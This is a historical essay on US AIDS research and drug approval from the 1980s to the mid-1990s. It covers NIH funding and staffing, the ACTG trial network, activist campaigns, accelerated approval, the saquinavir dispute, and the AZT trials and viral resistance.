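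Finding patients was slow too. An investigator in New York told the committee that only 3 of 150 people screened for one trial had qualified, largely because of strict entry rules. Black patients made up 35% of the city's AIDS cases but 9% of the people in ACTG trials there. Centres that enrolled very few patients still received their full funding, which raised the cost per patient and gave the centres little reason to enrol more.

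Results reached doctors late. NIAID announced 27 accomplishments of the network in May 1990, but only four had appeared in a scientific journal. Some of the unpublished data bore directly on treatments patients were already taking.

Many drug companies refused to work with the ACTG because they lost control of a drug once it entered the system. The largest public trial network could therefore do little to speed up those companies' drugs directly. But it drew many able doctors into AIDS research, and companies that ran their own trials needed those doctors.

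### More money than staff

Many of these failures came from a staff shortage at NIH. Congress set the budgets, but the White House budget office set the number of staff, and for years it did not let staffing keep up with funding. NIAID's AIDS division, founded in January 1986, had four people to manage $52.3 million that year. It had 13 people for $129.6 million in 1987 and 42 for $203.2 million in 1988. Staff typically worked eighty-hour weeks, and a third of them left each year.

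Contracts and cooperative agreements let NIH commit money quickly, but they worsened its staff shortage because they need far more supervision than ordinary grants. An NIH advisory group warned Congress in late 1986 that new AIDS money would not achieve its goal unless staff grew in proportion. The budget office did not relax its staffing limits until 1990.

Even an approved post could stay empty for months. In FY1988 NIH took 8.5 months on average to process a senior appointment, almost as long as it took to review a grant. The NIH hospital opened a 26-bed AIDS unit but could at first staff only 14 beds. Laboratory and office space for AIDS doubled between July 1988 and March 1990 but was still a quarter less than NIH had planned.

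### Thin basic research

NIH's institutes typically spend about 60% of their money on basic research. An Institute of Medicine committee put the share for AIDS at 43% in FY1983 and 31% in FY1990. NIH had bet on finding a quick cure with existing knowledge, but by 1991 the committee thought this had failed and that progress would depend on understanding the virus better.

Basic research on HIV received a falling share of NIH's AIDS budget, but its funding grew rapidly. Applying those percentages to the budget gives about $9 million in FY1983 and $230 million in FY1990, roughly 25 times as much. Spending on basic research was still small compared with the rest of the programme, though NIH also paid for some relevant immunology and virology out of its non-AIDS budget.

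### Displacement and spillovers

AIDS research drew staff from other NIH work in the 1980s, though there is little sign that it took money from other diseases. NIH's AIDS staff rose from 27 to 763 between 1982 and 1989, while the rest of its staff fell by 221. Only 9 of NIH's 235 AIDS positions in 1986 were new. Half of the cancer institute's 188 AIDS positions in 1989 had come from its other work.

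NIH wanted university scientists to move into AIDS research from other subjects, so it defined AIDS research narrowly enough that established researchers would have to change direction to qualify for the money. Although nobody counted the scientists who moved, the Institute of Medicine judged that the policy had worked. If so, other fields lost some of their best people even while their budgets grew, and the budget figures don't measure the effect of that loss.

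In *Annus Mirabilis*, a review of the year 1996, the activist organization Treatment Action Group claims that NIH's institutes diverted much of the AIDS money of the 1980s to other research, but it gives no figures. AIDS research is also hard to separate from other research. When Congress stopped setting an exact AIDS budget in FY1990, NIH began to count closely related immunology and microbiology as AIDS research. The Institute of Medicine's committee approved of the change because it thought the field needed more basic science.

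AIDS research also built on earlier cancer research. The "War on Cancer" of the 1970s had paid for a large programme on retroviruses, and its scientists turned their laboratories to HIV as soon as they suspected that a retrovirus caused AIDS. Researchers identified AZT as a drug against HIV using methods for screening cancer drugs. All of this would have been in place with a smaller AIDS budget, so none of it resulted from the surge.

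In return, work on HIV helped other fields. Scientists cloned and sequenced the CD4 protein, which helped immunologists understand its normal role as well as infection. HIV was also becoming the best understood retrovirus. Most of the scientists and doctors whom Congress's technical advisers interviewed in 1990 thought that AIDS research had already contributed substantially to virology, immunology and molecular biology. Many of them worked in the fields that had received the money, so their opinion is weak evidence of how large the benefit was.

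### The activists' audit of 1992

By the early 1990s activists had spent years criticising the ACTG, but no outsider had reviewed the rest of NIH's AIDS research. Gonsalves and Harrington (1992) did this for the Treatment Action Group in *AIDS Research at the NIH*. They read summaries of 2,625 outside grants and contracts and of hundreds of projects in NIH's own laboratories, which together made up the $800 million programme of FY1991. They presented the results at the international AIDS conference in Amsterdam in July 1992.

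Critics mainly complained that nobody was in charge. Eighteen institutes, centres and divisions each ran an AIDS programme, and Anthony Fauci, who was supposed to coordinate the programmes, could not move money between them. Fauci also directed NIAID and ran a laboratory there. Six institutes conducted clinical trials, while subjects such as wasting and the neurology of AIDS received too little support.

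New tasks also displaced existing AIDS research once growth slowed. In 1990 Congress told NIH to spend $40 million on research into children with AIDS but provided no extra money, so NIH took the money from trials for adults. In 1992 NIAID's pool for basic AIDS grants shrank by half to pay for a new round of ACTG awards and the research on children. Gonsalves and Harrington wanted NIH to fund 40% of basic AIDS applications again, and they wanted its whole budget doubled to $16 billion. They also wanted a single official with power over every institute's AIDS money.

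The two activists were not neutral observers, but the official reviewers of 1991 had found much the same lack of coordination. Neither the activists nor the reviewers could tell how close better treatment was. Treatment Action Group's *Basic Research on HIV Infection* (1993) reported few new drugs on the horizon, about two and a half years before the FDA approved the first protease inhibitor.

### A stronger Office of AIDS Research

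In response to the complaint, Congress passed a law in 1993 that gave the Office of AIDS Research control over AIDS budgets. According to NIH, a new AIDS institute would have disrupted research under way, so the office became an "institute without walls". William Paul, an immunologist, became its director.

The office had full control of the money for only one year before combination therapy arrived. In FY1995 Congress appropriated NIH's AIDS funds to the office, as the law intended. In FY1996, as Johnson records, the funds went straight to the institutes, because the House wanted NIH to have more freedom to follow scientific opportunities. Under a compromise for FY1997, the directors of NIH and the office jointly decided the total, and Congress sent the money through the office. Congress also allowed the directors to move up to 3% of the money between institutes during the year.

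The reform came too late to have much effect on the drugs of 1996, because all three protease inhibitors approved by that spring had entered human trials before the office first controlled a budget.

### The Levine report

Paul's office commissioned the first outside evaluation of NIH's AIDS research organised by subject instead of by institute. Arnold Levine, a virologist at Princeton, led a group of more than 100 scientists, company representatives and people from HIV organisations. They started in February 1995 and reported in March 1996, when the first protease inhibitor had been on sale for about three months.

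Their first recommendation was to double the share of the AIDS budget that went to research proposed by scientists themselves. According to an NIH press release (1996), they also called for a single vaccine programme, more work on the human immune system and one national network for trials in adults. The NIH Record (1996) reported that Levine told NIH's advisers the group was asking for different priorities within the existing budget, not more money.

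The harshest findings concerned clinical trials, on which NIH spent about $250 million a year. Cox's *OAR Advisory Panel Would Meld 12 Trials Networks into One* reported that only about half of this paid for high-quality research on AIDS treatments. A quarter went to poorly designed or poorly justified studies, and another quarter to work that had little to do with AIDS. NIH had twelve overlapping trial networks. It had spent $11 million testing the drug peptide T in a trial that the panel thought was not worth starting, and NIAID was running a fifteenth study of oral interferon after fourteen had suggested it did not work.

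The fractions are rough, because Cox was a Treatment Action Group activist as well as a panel member, and NIH's accounts were so inconsistent that similar programmes could appear to cost $3 million in one institute and $14 million in another. But if only half of the trial money was well spent after a decade of practice, the share was probably no higher in the late 1980s, when a handful of people ran a network that doubled in size from year to year. The same panel still credited NIH's trials with real progress.

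NIH's director, Harold Varmus, welcomed the report, and Paul drew up a plan to carry it out that included merging the adult trial networks. Benowitz found in *Observers Praise AIDS Report But Foresee Problems In Implementation* that many supporters doubted the changes would happen, and Treatment Action Group later complained of resistance from officials. A year after the report, the NIH Office of AIDS Research told Congress that the recommendations had helped determine how it divided the FY1997 money. The shift towards scientists' own proposals had begun earlier. By the end of 1996, NIH was funding 40% more new AIDS grants a year than before the office gained its powers, on a budget that had grown by about a third since FY1993.

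## How activists changed trials and drug approval

AIDS activists probably had more influence on how the United States tested and approved drugs than on how much it spent on research. The FDA and NIH made several changes that did not depend on a larger research budget. Between 1987 and 1992, the FDA made it easier for very ill patients to get unapproved drugs and began approving HIV drugs before anyone knew whether they prolonged life. NIH made its trials easier to join and gave patients' representatives seats on the committees that planned them.

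Other groups also wanted these changes. Conservatives wanted lighter regulation of drug companies, and cancer researchers already used several of the methods that activists asked for. The FDA had started to relax its rules before ACT UP's first large protest at the agency.

### Learning the science

ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee in New York did much of the technical work. Iris Long, who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years, taught the newcomers, few of whom had scientific training. Mark Harrington, who became one of the committee's leaders, had studied German critical theory and was writing scripts for a film company. He stayed up one night listing every word ACT UP's members would need to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary.

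The sociologist Epstein (1996) interviewed activists, scientists and officials for *Impure Science*, the fullest history of this work. Activists often began with the written plan for a single trial, then worked out how the drug was meant to act, what virologists knew about that process and which committee had approved the trial. Once activists could discuss these things fluently, researchers found it hard to avoid answering them.

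Epstein admits that he sympathises strongly with the activists, but some of the officials they criticised gave accounts similar to his. Louis Lasagna, who chaired a federal committee on the approval of cancer and AIDS drugs in 1989, thought the ACT UP delegation must have read everything he had ever written. Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, said activists probably had a better feel than the investigators for which trials would work.

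### The protests of 1988 and 1990

On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand people tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Takach (2022), in *How AIDS Activists Fought for Patients' Rights*, puts the crowd at about 1,500. Police arrested about 200 protesters. ACT UP had prepared a 35-page handbook explaining how the FDA worked and what was wrong with it, and a shorter version for reporters. The protesters wanted access to drugs as soon as phase 1 trials had shown them to be safe, and an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo. They also wanted trials to accept women, drug users and people of colour, and to let participants take other medicines to prevent infections.

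Two weeks later, a small group of activists met FDA officials with a list of about five priorities. David Barr, the lawyer, recalled that the activists knew the display outside had been theatre. The meeting went differently because the activists now understood the issues they were raising.

By 1990 the Treatment and Data Committee had decided that the FDA was no longer the main obstacle. The ACTG, NIAID's trial network, was spending most of its effort on large trials of AZT and its close relatives, while dozens of other compounds that worked against HIV in the test tube had not yet been tested in people. On 21 May 1990 a thousand demonstrators came to the NIH campus in Bethesda. They occupied the office of Daniel Hoth, who ran the ACTG, and police arrested 82 people. Activists found this protest harder to explain to the public because it concerned scientific priorities and nobody was visibly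 withholding a drug.

### Access before approval

The FDA had informal ways of letting desperately ill patients get unapproved drugs long before AIDS. In March 1987, the month activists founded ACT UP, the FDA announced a formal version called the Treatment IND. A company could supply a drug once its trials were nearly complete and the evidence suggested that it "may be effective". Companies could charge for the drug, but most insurers refused to pay. In July 1988 the FDA also let people import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. Patients had already formed "buyers' clubs" that smuggled in drugs, which made a ban hard to enforce.

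Activists wanted access to drugs much earlier, while trials were still under way. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral division, objected that patients who could get a drug without joining a trial would not join one, and then nobody would find out whether the drug worked. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied in 1988 that the restrictions were already spoiling the trials. Patients who joined only to get the drug took other medicines in secret, shared their pills to reduce the risk of getting only a placebo, and dropped out if they learned they were on one. He argued that if these patients could get the drug elsewhere, the remaining volunteers would be more likely to follow the rules.

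Jim Eigo and other members of ACT UP in New York turned this argument into a scheme called parallel track. People who could not join a trial would receive a drug free if it had passed phase 1 and looked promising, while the trial continued. Fauci endorsed the idea in June 1989, and the programme started that September with didanosine. According to the FDA's commissioner, Kessler (1994), in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, 26,000 patients received didanosine this way, and its maker collected safety data on nearly 8,000 people outside formal trials. Those data helped the drug win approval.

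Parallel track reached mainly patients who already had a private doctor. When the FDA approved stavudine in 1994, 85% of the people who had received it early were white. Cooper's worry also had some basis. Kessler conceded that wide availability could make it harder to tell whether a drug worked, since patients who feel a new drug is their only hope may not accept random assignment to an older one.

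### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

Unapproved drugs reached only some patients, and companies had little reason to give them away for long. Activists in San Francisco therefore pressed for earlier approval, which would let companies sell a drug and insurers pay for it. Earlier approval meant judging an HIV drug by a surrogate endpoint, such as the CD4 count, instead of waiting to see whether the drug reduced illness or deaths. The FDA already accepted blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint for heart drugs.

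A laboratory measure can predict illness without being a reliable surrogate endpoint. People with low CD4 counts fall ill sooner, but as the NIAID statistician Susan Ellenberg pointed out, a drug that raises the count won't necessarily keep them well. Several drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats were expected to save lives, because such heartbeats raise the risk of dying after a heart attack. In a large trial, however, deaths among the patients who took them rose by 250%. A surrogate endpoint can also miss a drug's benefit. Gamma interferon reduced infections in children with a rare immune disorder without changing either of the laboratory measures that researchers had expected it to improve.

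The evidence on CD4 counts was mixed. Harvard statistician Anastasios Tsiatis reanalyzed the original AZT trial and found that patients whose counts rose on the drug did better than those whose counts did not. But the rise in CD4 counts could not fully explain AZT's benefit. In February 1991 the FDA's outside advisers unanimously accepted the CD4 count as a basis for judging nucleoside analogues.

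The first test was didanosine, whose maker applied for approval in April 1991 with data from small trials that had no comparison group. The FDA took the unusual step of reviewing CD4 counts from a larger trial that was still running, and it approved the drug that October. The final results, in April 1992, showed a modest clinical benefit. The FDA's decision not to wait for them gave patients access about six months earlier.

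Zalcitabine went less well. Harrington sat on the advisory panel in April 1992 as the community's representative. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, a collection of documents with a later introduction, Harrington (2001) recalls voting for the drug's use with AZT because patients had so few other options, even though he had seen no evidence that it was safe and effective. The panel backed that use by eight votes to three, and the FDA approved it in June. The following year a larger trial found that adding zalcitabine to AZT gave no overall benefit in patients who had already taken AZT, but the drug stayed on the market.

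The FDA issued its final rules for accelerated approval in December 1992. The rules required companies to run confirmatory trials after approval. Activists had proposed much of this, as had people with other aims. Vice President Dan Quayle's Council on Competitiveness backed the idea as deregulation. New York activists worried from the start that companies would never run the confirmatory trials.

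### Who could join a trial, and who designed it

Trials commonly excluded anyone whose blood tests fell outside set limits or who took other medicines, because investigators wanted "clean" data from similar patients. These rules could keep people from treatment. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was losing sight to an AIDS-related infection, could not enter a trial of one drug because an earlier drug had failed. The rules also left doctors unsure whether results applied to their own patients. Black and Latino people made up 42% of adult AIDS cases in 1989 but 20% of the people in ACTG trials.

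The activists' most useful allies were NIH's own statisticians. Ellenberg picked up ACT UP's research agenda at the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, was surprised by how much of it was sensible, and later invited activists to join the statisticians' meetings. David Byar of the National Cancer Institute explained why many exclusions were unnecessary. When patients are assigned to treatments at random, those who take other medicines should be spread about evenly between the groups, so they don't bias the comparison. The statisticians influenced the activists too, and Eigo came to accept that a short placebo trial was sometimes the quickest way to get an answer patients needed.

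In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles, one by Byar and other statisticians and one by a leading ACTG researcher, that called for broader entry rules and a role for patients in planning trials. Many of the proposals were already standard in cancer research, and a Yale professor had argued for trials closer to ordinary practice in 1983. Activists therefore sped up the spread of existing methods more than they invented new ones. Nobody compared how fast similar trials enrolled patients before and after the rules changed, so it is impossible to say how many months this saved.

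Activists also ran trials themselves. In 1989 Project Inform gave Compound Q, an extract of Chinese cucumber root, to 42 people in three cities, without a placebo group. Two participants fell into comas. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist who curated an online exhibition about the movement, writes that studies of the drug showed no benefit and that it caused at least one death. Lein thinks activists learned a great deal about trial design from the episode. Delaney later admitted that finding answers took longer than expected.

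NIH opened the ACTG's committees only under pressure. Members of the Treatment and Data Committee forced their way into a meeting in late 1989, and officials offered them an advisory group. The activists wanted more and campaigned for a year, including at the May 1990 protest, before Fauci made all meetings open and gave each of 22 community representatives a regular seat on a committee.

A seat on a committee did not guarantee activists influence. In 1992 Harrington was on the committee that considered the ACTG's first trial of saquinavir. Roche, the drug's maker, had not established the highest dose that patients could tolerate, and the ACTG's statisticians warned that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. When Harrington raised these points, two senior researchers went into the hallway with Roche's representative, looked over some papers, and came back and said the dose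 was fine.

### The saquinavir dispute

The results of that trial came out in May 1994. It compared three drug combinations over 24 weeks in 302 people who had already taken AZT. CD4 counts rose by at least 50 cells or 50% in 39% of those who took saquinavir, AZT and zalcitabine, compared with 28% of those on saquinavir and AZT and 21% of those on AZT and zalcitabine. Roche prepared to apply for accelerated approval.

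On 16 June 1994, eight activists from four organisations, including the Treatment Action Group, asked the FDA to delay approving saquinavir. The Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) argued that too few people had taken the drug for long enough to show that it was safe, and that nobody had tested surrogate endpoints on a protease inhibitor. Roche had also failed to carry out the follow-up trials it had promised for zalcitabine. If the FDA approved saquinavir, researchers might feel obliged to compare every later protease inhibitor with a drug that nobody had shown to work.

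The letter proposed a "large simple trial" instead. Anyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500 could join and keep taking whatever nucleoside analogues they chose. The trial would randomly assign participants to add one of two doses of saquinavir or a placebo. It would compare rates of illness and death, so it needed few laboratory tests. According to Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*, the full plan called for 18,000 participants over two to five years.

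The number of patients was so large because the expected benefit was small. For one of its own trials, Roche assumed that 25% of patients would get worse within a year on zalcitabine alone, and that saquinavir could cut this to 12%. By a standard calculation, about 180 patients in each group are enough to detect that difference nine times out of ten. But the best earlier result in similar patients was a reduction of about 15%, which would lower 25% only to 21%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 2,650 patients in each group.

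Other activists were furious. *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) describes a circular that called the group's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". Delaney made the more substantial objection that people with AIDS did not have years to wait, and Project Inform held that worries about how best to use a drug were no reason to delay it. Jeff Getty of ACT UP/Golden Gate had expected to have a protease inhibitor at home by November. Kessler, who heard from both camps, reported a further argument that large trials would add little until better drugs came along, and that a small trial would be enough to show that a really effective drug worked.

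At a two-day FDA public hearing in September 1994, most of the activists who spoke opposed the Treatment Action Group. Nobody ran the 18,000-person trial, but Roche roughly doubled one of its main trials, to more than 3,000 people. The two camps then agreed on a goal, early access to saquinavir. According to POZ's *Kissy-Kissy* (1995), leading AIDS organisations jointly petitioned for it, and Roche opened a programme for 4,000 patients later that year. By November 1995 the Treatment Action Group supported accelerated approval, because large trials were now under way.

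Harrington thought the delay was fortunate. Only 4% of each dose of saquinavir reached the bloodstream. If thousands of people had started taking it in 1994, their virus might have become resistant to saquinavir and to the stronger drugs that followed. A later trial gives this some support. Patients who had taken saquinavir for about two years switched to indinavir, and after eight weeks their viral load had fallen by an average of 74%, whereas new users of protease inhibitors often saw falls of 99% or more. But only about two dozen people switched, and many had taken their earlier drugs one after another, which also encourages resistance.

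The delay may also have kept some people who died in 1995 from living long enough to receive better drugs. In May 1996 Roche reported that even this weak form of saquinavir prolonged survival in patients with advanced disease when they took it with a nucleoside analogue. But it is unclear whether the activists caused the delay. Harrington wrote in 1995 that the FDA had hesitated because only 99 patients had taken the three-drug combination and there were no large-scale safety data, so it might have hesitated even without the letter.

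Delaney's side was wrong to expect companies to reliably do their follow-up trials, as the case of zalcitabine had already shown. But the argument that a strong drug would not need a huge trial proved correct. In February 1996 Abbott announced that adding ritonavir to patients' existing drugs had halved deaths among people with advanced AIDS over six months. The Treatment Action Group also deserves some credit for that result, because it had designed the trial's comparison group, in which patients took a placebo alongside any nucleoside analogues they wanted. The group had also demanded that confirmatory trials be under way before approval, but Congress did not give the FDA explicit power to require this until December 2022.

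### How many months the changes saved

The FDA reviewed all three protease inhibitors unusually fast. At the start of the 1990s, it often took about two years to decide on an ordinary new drug. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return it agreed to work towards reviewing urgent drugs within six months and others within twelve. The table compares the actual review times with those two targets.

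| Drug | Approved | Main evidence | Review time | Saved against 6 months | Saved against 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saquinavir | December 1995 | CD4 count and viral load | 97 days | 3 months | 9 months |
| Ritonavir | 1 March 1996 | Survival | 72 days | 3½ months | 9½ months |
| Indinavir | 13 March 1996 | CD4 count and viral load | 42 days | 4½ months | 10½ months |

Ritonavir's approval mattered most to when effective treatment became available, because it was the first potent protease inhibitor on the market. Abbott had survival results, so the FDA could have approved the drug under its old rules. A six-month review would have ended in June 1996 and a twelve-month review in December. Fast review brought a potent protease inhibitor to ordinary patients four to ten months sooner.

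The lower figure is more plausible, and activists can claim credit for only part of it. Kessler noted that the FDA had approved each of the first four HIV drugs in less than seven months. It approved one of them, AZT, in the month ACT UP was founded, so the agency was willing to move quickly on AIDS drugs before ACT UP had pressured it. By 1996 Congress was also pressing for faster decisions, according to POZ's account of indinavir's approval.

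Accelerated approval saved more time for saquinavir and indinavir than for ritonavir. Saquinavir's survival results came five months after its approval, and they would still have needed review. Indinavir's came from an ACTG trial that reported in 1997, so without a surrogate endpoint Merck might have waited about a year longer to sell the drug. The delay would probably have been shorter than that, since Merck would have had reason to start a survival trial earlier. Patients could have taken ritonavir in the meantime, but BioWorld (1996) predicted that doctors and patients would prefer indinavir at first, so having fewer drugs to choose from would have mattered.

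The prospect of quick approval could also have saved time earlier, by persuading companies to invest in HIV drugs. Kessler had hoped it would, but by 1994 he feared it had mainly encouraged small improvements on existing drugs for narrow groups of patients. The prospect of quick approval can hardly explain why Roche began work on saquinavir, because the drug had already been through its first human trials when the FDA issued the final rules.

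## Why treatment with one or two drugs failed

Every HIV drug on sale before December 1995 was a nucleoside analogue. Taking one of these drugs held back the disease for a year or two. Taking two prolonged life, but about a third of the people who took the more effective pair died within three years. The virus kept multiplying during treatment, though more slowly, and became resistant to the drugs. Doctors took most of a decade to establish this because the first trials were too short to show it, and CD4 counts rose even in patients who got no lasting benefit.

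### A cancer compound that Burroughs Wellcome screened in 1984

The chemist Jerome Horwitz made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, and about a decade later another group showed that it blocked a mouse leukaemia virus, according to *Drug Repurposing Approaches to Combating Viral Infections*. That virus is a retrovirus, like HIV, but nobody yet knew of a retrovirus that made people ill, so the finding had no medical use. Before HIV was known, the Belgian virologist Erik De Clercq also tested AZT against herpes and other viruses and found no effect. In *Selected Milestones in Antiviral Drug Development*, he regrets leaving mouse retroviruses out of those tests.

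In 1984, once scientists knew that a retrovirus caused AIDS, the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began to screen its nucleoside analogues. According to the trial judge's ruling in a later patent dispute, *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (Howard, 1993), the company's chemist Janet Rideout chose AZT for testing on 29 October 1984. Her colleague Martha St. Clair then found that low concentrations of the drug acted strongly against two mouse retroviruses.

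The company could not test its compounds against HIV in human cells, but NIH could. On 4 February 1985 the company sent a sample labelled "Compound S" to Samuel Broder of the National Cancer Institute. Hiroaki Mitsuya tested it there in mid-February, and on 20 February Broder phoned the company to say that the compound worked.

NIH later claimed that Broder and Mitsuya were co-inventors. The courts disagreed, because under patent law the inventor is whoever first had the complete idea, and the company had drafted its patent application two weeks before NIH's result. Even the government's own *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Days, Hunger and colleagues) accepted that reading of the law. The ruling decided who owned AZT, but it gives little indication of how long the company would have needed to get the same test done elsewhere.

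Publicly funded work in NIH's own laboratory helped identify the first HIV drug early in FY1985. This was before the first of the large budget increases, so the surge in funding did not contribute.

### Nineteen deaths against one

Burroughs Wellcome then tested AZT against a placebo in 282 people who had AIDS or a serious illness that often preceded it. They were to take a capsule every four hours for 24 weeks. The company stopped the trial early, in September 1986, because 19 of the 137 people on placebo had died, compared with 1 of the 145 on AZT. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) also reports opportunistic infections in 45 people on placebo and 24 on AZT. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987, only 25 months after Mitsuya's test.

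AZT clearly postponed death in very ill people, but the trial could not show for how long because only 27 participants had completed the full 24 weeks when it ended. CD4 counts rose in patients on AZT, but in those who already had AIDS they had returned to their starting level after 12 weeks, a possible sign of trouble.

The drug was also hard to tolerate. *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) describes nausea, severe headaches and damage to the bone marrow, where the body makes blood cells. About a quarter of the people on AZT became severely anaemic, compared with 4% on placebo.

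After 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on AZT, keeping anyone on placebo would have been very hard to justify. But once everyone could get AZT, researchers no longer had a comparison group to show how long the benefit lasted.

### Treating people before they fell ill

If AZT helped people who were close to death, it might do more for people whose immune systems still worked. NIAID's trial network, the ACTG, tested this in a trial called ACTG 019. The trial's first report, *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990), covered 1,338 people without symptoms whose CD4 counts were below 500. They took a placebo, 500 mg of AZT (officially called zidovudine) a day, or 1,500 mg a day. After an average of 55 weeks, 33 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 on the low dose and 14 on the high dose. CD4 counts rose in both AZT groups.

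The trial's investigators ended the placebo comparison in 1989 and offered everyone AZT. Goldschmidt reported in *Zidovudine for Asymptomatic HIV-Infected Patients* that the FDA then approved the drug for anyone with a CD4 count below 500. The trial also showed that a third of the usual dose worked at least as well and did much less harm to the blood, which was probably its most lasting contribution. The trial did not establish whether early treatment helped people live longer.

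The British and French medical research agencies had begun a longer trial, Concorde, in October 1988. They assigned 1,749 people without symptoms to take AZT immediately or to wait until they became ill. A year later, after the American result, the organisers also let doctors start AZT in people whose CD4 counts stayed low. By the end, 418 of the 872 people in the deferred group had taken it. The trial therefore compared early AZT with later AZT, rather than AZT with nothing. Still, before they became ill, people in the immediate group spent 81% of their time on AZT, compared with 16% for people in the deferred group.

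The full *Concorde* report appeared in 1994, after a median follow-up of 3.3 years. Immediate AZT had raised CD4 counts by about 30 cells relative to deferred treatment, and the gap lasted at least three years. But 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died within three years. Three-year survival was 92% with immediate treatment and 94% with deferred treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

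### Why the two trials seemed to disagree

ACTG 019 appeared to show that early AZT worked, while Concorde appeared to show that it did not. Much of the conflict disappears when the trials are compared over the same length of time. Concorde's statisticians selected the participants who would have qualified for ACTG 019 and counted cases of serious illness and death in the first 55 weeks. They found 24 cases among 505 people on immediate AZT and 37 among 509 in the deferred group, a reduction of about a third. Over the whole trial, there was no difference between these two groups.

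*The duration of zidovudine benefit in persons with asymptomatic HIV infection* followed 1,565 participants in ACTG 019 for an average of 2.6 years and also found that AZT's advantage shrank with time. Those who had started on AZT lived no longer than those who had started on placebo. Paul Volberding, who led the trial, said the benefit lasted no more than one or two years in most people, according to The Pharma Letter's *Zidovudine trial adds nothing new*.

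Two other American trials compared early with late treatment. *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* enrolled people with mild symptoms, and *A comparison of immediate with deferred zidovudine therapy for asymptomatic HIV-infected adults* (1995) enrolled people with CD4 counts of 500 or more. The table lists the trials by length of follow-up.

| Trial | Typical follow-up | AIDS, early AZT against late AZT or placebo | Deaths, early against late |
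|---|---|---|---|
| ACTG 019, first report | 1.1 years | 11 (low dose) and 14 (high dose) against 33 | Too early to judge |
| People with mild symptoms | Over 2 years | 28 against 48 | 23 against 20 |
| Concorde | 3.3 years | 176 against 171 (AIDS or death) | 96 against 76 |
| CD4 count of 500 or more | 4.8 years | 81 (low dose) and 74 (high dose) against 81 (AIDS or death) | 47 and 46 against 51 |

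*Zidovudine, didanosine, and zalcitabine in the treatment of HIV infection* (1999) settled the question by pooling the records of 7,722 people from nine trials. Immediate AZT raised the chance of being alive without AIDS after one year from 96% to 98%. This halved the risk of AIDS or death, as ACTG 019 had suggested, but spared only two people in every hundred. After six years, 54% of each group were alive without AIDS, and overall survival was also practically the same.

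### What Concorde did to the CD4 count

The Concorde trial's first results came out in April 1993, four months after the FDA issued its final rules for accelerated approval. AZT raised patients' CD4 counts for three years but did not help them live longer or stay well. The organisers wrote that they might have stopped the trial early with a "false-positive result" if they had judged AZT by how long it took a patient's count to fall by half.

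The organisers suggested that AZT might push poorly working CD4 cells into the blood, where they would be counted without helping the patient, or that the rise in CD4 count might be too small to have much effect. In the second year of the trial, people in the deferred group lost about 50 cells a year, so a gain of 30 cells would offset only about seven months of decline. Concorde was too small to rule out a benefit of that size, since it could have missed a reduction in AIDS and deaths of up to about a fifth. But the pooled trials, which included 1,351 deaths, are compatible with early AZT reducing the death rate by at most 6%.

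The CD4 count still had some use under either explanation, and Concorde's organisers thought that a drug with a larger or longer effect on CD4 cells might well help patients. But after 1993 a company could no longer expect a modest rise in CD4 cells to persuade sceptical doctors. The activists who asked the FDA to delay saquinavir in 1994 were reacting to this problem. It also gave researchers a stronger reason to want a direct measure of the virus.

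### How researchers found resistance in patients

By the time the Concorde results came out, virologists already had a good explanation for AZT's fading effect. In March 1989 Brendan Larder, of Wellcome's laboratories in England, and Douglas Richman, of the University of California, San Diego, reported tests on virus from patients who had taken AZT for different lengths of time. They measured how much of the drug it took to stop each sample from growing. Virus from untreated people was sensitive to AZT. After six months or more of treatment, most samples were less sensitive, and some took a hundred times as much AZT to stop.

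Later that year Larder and Kemp (1989), in *Multiple mutations in HIV-1 reverse transcriptase confer high-level resistance to zidovudine (AZT)*, traced the resistance to mutations in reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that AZT blocks. They compared five pairs of virus samples, each pair taken from the same patient before and after the virus became resistant. The resistant samples shared three mutations, and some had a fourth. A virus they built with all four was highly resistant, which showed that these mutations were enough to cause resistance.

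HIV makes many copying errors, and a few of the resulting viruses happen to tolerate AZT. These multiply while the drug holds back the rest. Resistance usually takes months to emerge this way, so the 1986 placebo trial had almost no chance of detecting it.

Resistance also helps explain why AZT worked longer for some people than for others. *Effect of stage of disease and drug dose on zidovudine susceptibilities* tested 97 samples from 73 people and found that resistance developed more slowly in those with few symptoms or high CD4 counts. In ACTG 019, AZT's benefit lasted longer in people who started with higher counts, but it did not extend their lives. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* (Geffen and Low, 2017), a history of the debate over early treatment, suggests that people who started early were more likely to carry resistant virus by the time they fell ill, when they needed AZT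 most.

### Didanosine, zalcitabine and the two-drug trials

Soon after publishing on AZT in October 1985, Broder's laboratory found that several close relatives of the drug also blocked HIV, including didanosine (ddI) and zalcitabine (ddC), as De Clercq recounts in *Sixty Years at the Rega Institute*. These became the next two AIDS drugs, but approval took five or six years, compared with two for AZT.

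Neither didanosine nor zalcitabine was much better as a replacement for AZT. In a trial among people for whom AZT had stopped working or who could not tolerate it, zalcitabine did at least as well as didanosine, but two-thirds of patients on each drug had side effects. Zalcitabine more often caused nerve damage and mouth sores, while didanosine more often caused diarrhoea and stomach pain. Still, there was reason to combine the drugs, because virus resistant to AZT often remained sensitive to the other two, and their side effects differed from AZT's.

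The first large test of a two-drug combination was the 1993 trial of AZT with zalcitabine, and its results were discouraging. According to *Combination and monotherapy with zidovudine and zalcitabine* (1995), all 1,001 participants had already taken AZT for at least six months, so in many of them zalcitabine was probably working almost alone.

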